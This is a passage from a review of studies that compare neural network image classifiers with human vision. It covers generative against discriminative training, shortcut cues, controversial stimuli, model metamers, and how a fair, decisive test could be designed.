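An ordinary classifier already computes a score s(x, y) for each label y, given an image x. Chang Ortega and colleagues treat the energy as minus this score. The scores then define two probabilities:

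p(y|x) = exp(s(x, y)) / S(x)

p(x) = S(x) / Z

S(x) is the sum of exp(s(x, y)) over all the labels, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two labels, and an image scores 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. An image that scores 1 and −1 also has an 88% probability of being a cat, but its S(x) is about seven times smaller, so the model assigns the image itself about one-seventh the probability. The model can therefore use one set of scores both to classify images and to measure how typical they are.

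Training maximises a mixture of the two tasks:

(1 − α) × average log p(y|x) + α × c × average log p(x)

The mixing weight α is 0 for purely discriminative training and 1 for purely generative training. The factor c rescales the generative part so that both parts change the network's weights by similar amounts. Nobody can calculate Z, because it covers every possible image. Instead, training raises the scores of real images and lowers the scores of images that the network produces. The network produces these images by repeatedly adjusting a starting image to make it more probable.

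The researchers trained networks with values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six tests.

| Test | What people did | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Chose which of two distorted patches looked more like the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Rated the glossiness of computer-generated surfaces | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Labelled small photographs, with some disagreement | 0.8 |
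| Altered photographs | Labelled distorted pictures | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture | Labelled pictures with conflicting shape and texture | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Important regions | Marked the parts of a photograph that helped them to recognise the object | 0.3 |

The gloss test reverses an earlier finding. In 2021, Katherine Storrs and colleagues reported that a generative network predicted people's ratings better than a discriminative one, which seemed to show that people learn about materials by modelling what they see. But the two networks had different architectures. When Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the architecture the same, the purely discriminative network predicted the ratings better than the purely generative one. An equal mixture of the two did better than either, and better than both networks from 2021.

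A mixture came closest to people on every test, but the network with an α of 1 was bound to do badly on any test that requires labels. Its objective doesn't train it to match labels to images, so its label scores remain random. The network with an α of 0.9 did learn the labels and was never the best either, which is better evidence against too much generative training.

A best value near 0.5 is compatible with the view that generative classifiers are the most human-like. Without the rescaling, an equal mixture would maximise log p(x, y), the natural objective for a generative classifier. The purely generative end of the scale is a model of images that ignores labels, so a best value near 0.5 does not imply that the ideal is halfway between a discriminative classifier and a generative one. However, the rescaling makes an exact comparison impossible.

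Shape bias increased steadily with α and reached almost 70% in the best mixtures. This is the clearest evidence that a generative objective makes networks rely on shape, because the architecture, data and image size stayed the same. Chang Ortega and colleagues give the familiar explanation that a model of whole images has to capture shape. The best α for this test was still moderate, apparently because they also compared the networks' accuracy with people's.

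The mixtures scored higher on error consistency than the networks at either end of the scale, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had learned from far more varied images and from text. The researchers acknowledge that their method takes a lot of computation and needs careful tuning to keep training stable, and that others should repeat the experiment with modern architectures and larger datasets. They devised their explanations for the different best values of α after seeing the results, and for most of the tests they trained only two networks at each value.

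### Misleading cues

People can usually recognise a cow on a beach, whereas a classifier may depend on the grass that often surrounds cows. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested whether generative classifiers avoid relying on such misleading cues in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. In the training images of one dataset, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handles worst.

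They trained a diffusion model on each of four image datasets and a language model on online comments. To classify a comment, they calculated how probable its words were given each possible label. The table compares these classifiers with standard discriminative ones. The hard test measures worst-group accuracy, except in Camelyon, where it measures accuracy on images from a new hospital.

| Dataset and task | Familiar data: standard | Familiar data: generative | Hard test: standard | Hard test: generative |
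|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA: blond hair, which is rare among the men | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon: tumours in tissue samples | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW: land use in satellite images | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments, which may mention particular social groups | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

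The generative classifiers also beat three discriminative methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues, though by only half a percentage point on CelebA. On CivilComments, the improvement came with a drop of about 11 points on familiar data, which many users would consider too large.

Li and colleagues think the advantage arises because discriminative training stops rewarding improvement once a network has found a shortcut, while a generative network still has to account for the rest of the input. Measurements on CivilComments fit this explanation, since the gradients from typical comments quickly faded in the discriminative network but not in the generative one.

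However, the image classifiers differed in architecture and size as well as in their objective. The discriminative ones were ResNets, whereas the diffusion model was a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks an image and then restores it to full size. The U-Net had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in ResNet-50. Larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, so size alone is probably not the explanation, but the experiment doesn't show whether the architecture matters.

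Extra data also helped on Waterbirds, where an encoder trained on other images compressed each picture for the diffusion model. When Li and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple statistical method fitted only to the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the standard network's 32.2%. On Camelyon, however, the simpler method did better than the encoder.

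The 32.2% is a low baseline. Li and colleagues trained their ResNets from scratch and chose the settings without information about the groups. Just Train Twice, one of the discriminative methods they tried, scored 32.9% this way. *SAGE* (2026) lists 86.7% for the same method in a different setup, which used group labels to choose the settings, and 88.7% for another discriminative method that used no group labels. Researchers in this field often start from networks pretrained on photographs, which probably explains much of the difference. Discriminative methods can therefore also do well on Waterbirds.

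The text experiment is a cleaner comparison, because Li and colleagues also trained the same language-model architecture in three ways.

| Objective | Accuracy on familiar comments | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the label from the text | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predict the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Predict the text from the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Learning to predict the text didn't help unless the network also used those predictions to classify. Since p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y) are equal, a perfect model would classify equally well with either, so the difference must come from how imperfect networks learn the two forms. The size of the benefit also depends on which discriminative network is used for comparison, since one with a different architecture reached 53.3%.

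Li and colleagues then used an artificial problem to study when a generative method should do better than a discriminative one. Each example had one reliable feature, one misleading feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and about a thousand irrelevant features. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative method, gave the misleading feature almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression, a discriminative method, needed thousands to do the same. But when the researchers made the reliable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one on both familiar and unusual examples. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on the features that vary least within a class, which may not be the features people use.

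### Backgrounds and large objects

Newer evidence suggests that some generative classifiers depend on backgrounds more than discriminative networks do. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, using versions with the same text encoder for the labels. They replaced the backgrounds in photographs of 20 kinds of object with unusual colours or textures.

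| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Unusual colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Unusual texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The likely cause is that a diffusion classifier scores a label by adding up its errors over the whole image. Small errors spread over a large background or a large object can therefore outweigh a big error on a small object. In another test, the classifiers had to choose between a correct caption and one that named a wrong object. Stable Diffusion chose correctly 95% of the time when the wrong name replaced that of the largest object, but only 59% of the time when it replaced that of a smaller object. OpenCLIP's accuracy for smaller objects was 77%.

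Stable Diffusion did better than OpenCLIP in one respect. When a picture contained two objects of different colours, it was less likely to attribute one object's colour to the other. With naturally coloured fruit, it made this mistake 64% of the time and OpenCLIP made it 87% of the time, so neither was close to human performance.

These results don't contradict those on Waterbirds, because Li and colleagues trained their diffusion models on the labels in question, whereas Fathi and colleagues used a general image generator. The results do show that modelling the whole image can be a disadvantage when most of it is irrelevant. Some of the weakness may be due to the scoring rule rather than to what the network has learned. According to *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (2025), changing how much each level of noise counts significantly improved the accuracy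 of one version of Stable Diffusion 3 on realistic tasks, but did little for Stable Diffusion 2.

### How much credit does the objective deserve?

The best-supported claim is that generative training makes networks rely more on shape. Chang Ortega and colleagues found this effect when they changed only the training objective, and Stable Diffusion and Parti both reached a human level of shape bias without shrunken images. But other changes, including repainted training images, added noise and blur, have the same effect, so human-like use of shape is poor evidence that a network or a brain has learned generatively.

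The case is weaker for human-like mistakes. Adding some generative training made errors more human-like in the controlled experiment, but a discriminative network with filtered images had the highest error consistency in any of these studies. For misleading cues, the matched text experiment supports the generative objective, but the networks in the image experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. None of the datasets that Li and colleagues used includes human answers, so even clearly better scores on them would show only that a network avoids certain errors, not that it sees as people do.

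Blurring the images also brought OpenCLIP, a discriminative network, closer to human performance. Its error consistency was 0.15 below the human level on the original images and 0.06 below it on blurred ones. More than half of the apparent difference therefore disappeared without any change to the network's weights, because blurring removed detail that people could not see.

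## What evidence would settle the question?

If blurring a network's images can make its mistakes more like human mistakes, ordinary test scores are a weak basis for conclusions about neural networks in general. Better experiments can help, but they can establish one answer to the question much more easily than the other.

### Why success and failure count differently

One network's success can show that neural networks can do a task, but it settles the question only if both sides agree on the tests in advance. Otherwise critics can demand a new test each time a network succeeds, just as defenders can respond to any failure by asking for another network.

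They also have to agree on which kinds of input to include. If a network correctly classifies 1,000 photographs chosen at random from a collection, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on that collection is below about 0.3%, because a network with a higher error rate would get all 1,000 right less than 5% of the time. We can't infer from this how the network would do on drawings.

One way failures can count seriously against the whole class of deep networks is through a theorem that covers every network, or at least every network people could train. The hidden-parity result comes close, but people can't learn that task from examples either, and nobody has yet proved a similar limit for something people do easily.

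The second way is to show that networks fail across designs that differ in every respect that might matter. With two architectures, two datasets, two objectives and two learning procedures, researchers could train 2⁴ = 16 networks, one for each combination. If all 16 failed, no single choice, such as a convolutional architecture, could explain the failures. This would be strong evidence but not proof, because both objectives might have a flaw that a third would avoid.

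### Images on which networks disagree

Accurate networks mostly give the same answers on ordinary images, so these images reveal little about which network is most like people. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) created images on which two networks disagree. Whatever people see in such an image, at least one of the networks must differ from them.

The method starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a score. Suppose the aim is for network A to detect a 7 and network B a 3. The score for an image x is

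min{p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x)}

Here p_A(7|x) is the probability network A assigns to a 7 being present in x. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, 0.8 and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The score is the smallest of these, 0.8, so it is high only if both networks are confident and contradict each other.

Golan and colleagues compared nine classifiers of handwritten digits. They showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones, and asked how likely each image was to contain each digit. People could also answer that an image contained no digit. The generative network by Schott and colleagues, which had also resisted attacks on digits, best predicted their answers. When two ordinary discriminative networks disagreed, the image usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks.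 When a discriminative network disagreed with the generative one, people could almost always see the digit that the generative network had detected.

The generative network didn't work on CIFAR-10 photographs, so a second experiment with 60 people used a hybrid network trained with both kinds of objective. It predicted people's answers better than the other six classifiers did. One of those six was a discriminative network with the same architecture, but the hybrid also adjusted each image 20 times before classifying it, so its training may not fully explain its better predictions. The experiment by Chang Ortega and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of training because they changed only the mixture of objectives.

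In both experiments, other people's answers predicted a person's answers better than any network's did. The networks' rankings also depended on the images. When the images were only ordinary digits and photographs, discriminative networks predicted people's answers best.

Tests on ordinary images can miss differences between networks. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six networks with essentially the same architecture but different objectives and training images. They asked 864 people to judge how different the two faces in a pair looked. On randomly chosen faces seen from the front, all six networks predicted the judgements about equally well. On controversial faces, for which the networks' predictions disagree, two of the networks did clearly worse than the other four. Both had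 learned only from computer-generated faces, one by identifying them and the other by reconstructing them.

Even so, no single training objective did best on every test. When the heads faced different ways, the best networks were one trained to work out the shape, texture and lighting behind each picture and one trained to reconstruct real photographs. On photorealistic faces, a network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. A researcher who had used only one set of faces would have drawn too general a conclusion about which objective makes a network most humanlike.

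### Aiming the test at the right network

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four of the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. They made 1,008 pictures with an image generator so that people would see something like an object instead of noise. For each picture, people chose between the two labels that a pair of networks favoured.

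| What predicted a person's choice | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A network, on pictures designed to make it disagree with another network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same network, on pictures designed for other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| The majority of other people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The figures near 50% look worse than they are, because the four networks' average has to be about 50%. Two networks always disagree about the pictures designed for them, and a person has to choose one of their two labels, so each choice matches exactly one network. But a network that categorised pictures as people do would have stood out. Such a network scored about 86% to 88% in simulations by Reznik and colleagues, whereas the best real network scored 51.3%.

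Pictures designed for other networks give a better idea of the general gap between networks and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other adversarially trained classifiers, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers that best resisted attacks were no closer to people than the rest.

All four networks seemed much more humanlike on images designed for other networks. A new network should therefore be tested on images designed to expose its own errors. Otherwise, the comparison will unfairly favor it over older networks that researchers have already attacked. Researchers have not yet tested generative classifiers this way on ImageNet.

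### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

Researchers can also search for inputs that look different to people but produce the same response in a network, the reverse of adversarial examples. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these inputs model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

If a layer had a single unit that added two pixel values, it would output 0.8 for both 0.2 + 0.6 and 0.7 + 0.1, so later layers could not distinguish the two pairs. Real layers have many units, but they also discard information. To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues start with noise and adjust it until it produces almost exactly the same activations in a chosen layer as a real photograph. All later layers then respond to the two images in nearly the same way. If the network discards only what people ignore when they recognise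 an object, people should still be able to recognise the object in the metamer.

People could recognise metamers made from early layers, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on metamers made from the last layers of ten standard image networks, and many of those images looked like noise. The same happened with networks that recognise speech and with image networks trained without labels. Training on repainted photographs, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't help. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still did worse on them than on ordinary photographs.

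Other networks usually failed to recognise these metamers too, which suggests that a standard network ignores much information that other networks use. Adversarial examples that transfer, by contrast, exploit fragile features that networks share. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this interpretation, because its metamers could be recognisable when they matched several networks at once. An unrecognisable metamer is therefore strong evidence against one trained network as a model of human vision, but weak evidence about deep networks in general.

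Each person, too, may ignore something that other people notice. Nobody can check this by making metamers for a human brain, because the method requires access to every activation. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced these peculiarities in networks, so recognition does not inevitably produce them.

Passing the metamer test proves little unless the network can also do the task. A network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

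### Five checks for a fair comparison

A network can also seem human because the experiment was too easy, or inhuman because the experiment was unfair. Funke and colleagues suggest five checks:

- Isolate the factor under study, since people and networks differ in many ways at once.
- Give people and networks conditions that are as similar as possible.
- Distinguish a mechanism that is enough for a task from one that the task requires. Feedback might help a network to compare shapes, for example, but ResNet-50 learned to do so without it.
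- Test whether the result holds for other images and tasks.
- Look for solutions that would not occur to a person.

They illustrate the last two with an experiment on outlines. Each image contained several short lines and one larger figure made of straight segments. The figure was either closed or had a gap. People distinguished closed figures from open ones with 88.39% accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on these images reached 99.95%, so it seemed to have learned what a closed figure is.

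Funke and colleagues then tested the same network on 15 variations without further training. It still did well when the figures were curved or had more sides, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines had a different thickness or colour. People still scored 90.52% when the lines were white instead of black.

People are thought to judge whether a figure is closed by following its outline, but the task didn't require this. A network limited to patches of 33 by 33 pixels, far too small to contain the figure, still reached almost 90% accuracy. It apparently relied on short lines with a loose end, which could belong only to an open figure because the distracting lines were all longer. ResNet-50 must have used something else, since it succeeded on one variation of the task where this clue was hidden and the other network failed, but its method remains unknown.

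The second check explains why networks seemed to lack the sudden drop in recognition that people show when a patch of a photograph becomes too small. On patches chosen for people, the share of people who recognised the object fell by an average of 0.71 at the critical step, while the accuracy of computer vision systems fell by 0.14. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had concluded from this that people use features and processes these systems lack.

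When Funke and colleagues let a network determine its own smallest recognisable patches, its probability for the correct label fell by 0.99. But people and the network still depend on different patches. The two numbers are also not quite comparable, because 0.71 is a change in the share of people, while 0.99 is a change in one network's confidence, which can easily shift more abruptly than an average over many people.

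### Human answers and human methods

A network might pass all these accuracy tests and still recognise objects by a method unlike ours. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, distinguish between matching people's average accuracy, making errors on the same images, and helping to explain how people see. They judge networks to be promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition.

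Brain recordings suggest that the methods are diverging as networks become more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared networks with recordings from the part of the monkey brain most important for recognising objects. Networks predicted the recordings better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, but networks more accurate than that tended to predict them less well. A second set of recordings gave a similar pattern.

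Third, they compared strategies. People marked the parts of photographs they considered important for recognising the object, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched people best. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

This last result needs some caution because people may not know which parts of an image they use, and Wichmann and Geirhos argue that maps of important pixels do not adequately explain what a network has learned. The brain recordings have neither problem, so the agreement between the three comparisons strengthens the case.

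A network can be more accurate than people and still make errors like theirs. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects, and 34 were more accurate than people. Thirty of those 34 had lower error consistency with people than people had with one another, but the other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level. Their exact scores are uncertain because there were only 80 images. The result also covers only silhouettes, and models that did well on one of the study's four tasks often did poorly on another.

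Linsley and colleagues do not blame neural networks as a class either. They added a term to the training objective that rewards a network for relying on the parts of an image that people marked. The resulting networks matched the marks better, as intended. They also predicted the brain recordings better and responded to adversarial attacks more like people, although the new term rewarded neither. Lakatos wanted repairs to produce unexpected successes of this kind. The networks' failure to use human strategies therefore seems to come largely from the training objective, which ordinarily rewards any strategy that gives the right label.

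We also need to decide how closely a network must match people before we say it works as they do. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a network should differ from a brain no more than one brain differs from another, in both behaviour and internal activity. This standard is sensible because people differ, so no model can be expected to match everyone. But under the paper's definition, a network can pass if a statistical test fails to find a difference, and a test with few brains could easily miss a large one. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable difference beforehand and collect enough data to rule out anything greater.

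The choice of measure also matters. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that very different networks get practically equal scores for predicting human brain activity, and that on one common measure the best ones predict a person's brain activity as well as another person's does. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues found that a trained network and one with random weights could predict brain activity about equally well while capturing different parts of it. If a network with random weights can do well on a measure, a high score is poor evidence that a network uses the same method as humans.

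### Designing a decisive test

Settling whether a generative classifier avoids the adversarial errors of discriminative ones would require a test with five parts.

1. **Change one factor.** Researchers train a generative and a discriminative version with the same architecture, size, images and amount of computation. They train each version many times, because random starting weights also affect the result. If accuracy typically varies by two percentage points between runs, they need about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points.
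2. **Attack each version separately.** The attackers know everything about the version they are attacking, spend the same effort on both, and did not design either. As the tests of DiffPure showed, attacks by a defence's own designers are not enough.
3. **Use unfamiliar kinds of image.** An independent group chooses them after training has finished, as a check that the network hasn't learned to resist only familiar changes. This test isn't impossible for networks to pass. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the best models matched or slightly exceeded people on artificial distortions that they had probably never seen in training.
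4. **Test people under matched conditions.** They see the same altered images, with the same detail and the same choice of labels. Researchers also measure how often people agree with one another, and whether the attacks have really changed what some pictures show.
5. **Define failure beforehand.** If people classify 90% of the attacked images correctly, the two sides might agree that a network must score at least 85%. It passes if the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy lies entirely above 85%, and fails if the interval lies entirely below. If the interval includes 85%, the researchers need more images. With 1,000 images, it would extend about 2.2 points either way.

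The best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, which is about 74% accurate under attack, would clearly fail by this standard. Psychologists already use some of these safeguards. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a study of how people choose between options. The researchers registered their prediction in advance and used choices for which rival theories made different predictions.

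If only the generative version passed, the generative objective would explain the success. If both passed, a generative objective would be unnecessary. If both failed, the claim about this generative classifier would be false, but a different architecture or a better generative model might still succeed. None of these results would show whether a successful network used a human method. Testing that would require controversial images, metamers and comparisons of errors.

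The table matches each claim about networks with the results that would support or refute it.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Some network can represent the task | Weights that give the right answers, whether a person or a training program found them | A proof that no architecture has such weights |
| People can train a network to do the task with a given amount of data and time | One network trained within those limits that passes the agreed tests | A proof that covers every permitted way of training; failures of very different designs would make the claim less likely without refuting it |
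| A particular network has learned the task | Success on unfamiliar kinds of input and under adaptive attacks designed for that network | Systematic errors that people do not make under matched conditions |
| A particular network does the task in the human way | Errors, responses to controversial images and internal activity that differ from people's no more than people differ from one another, along with metamers that people recognise | Metamers that people cannot recognise, or reliance on features that people do not use |
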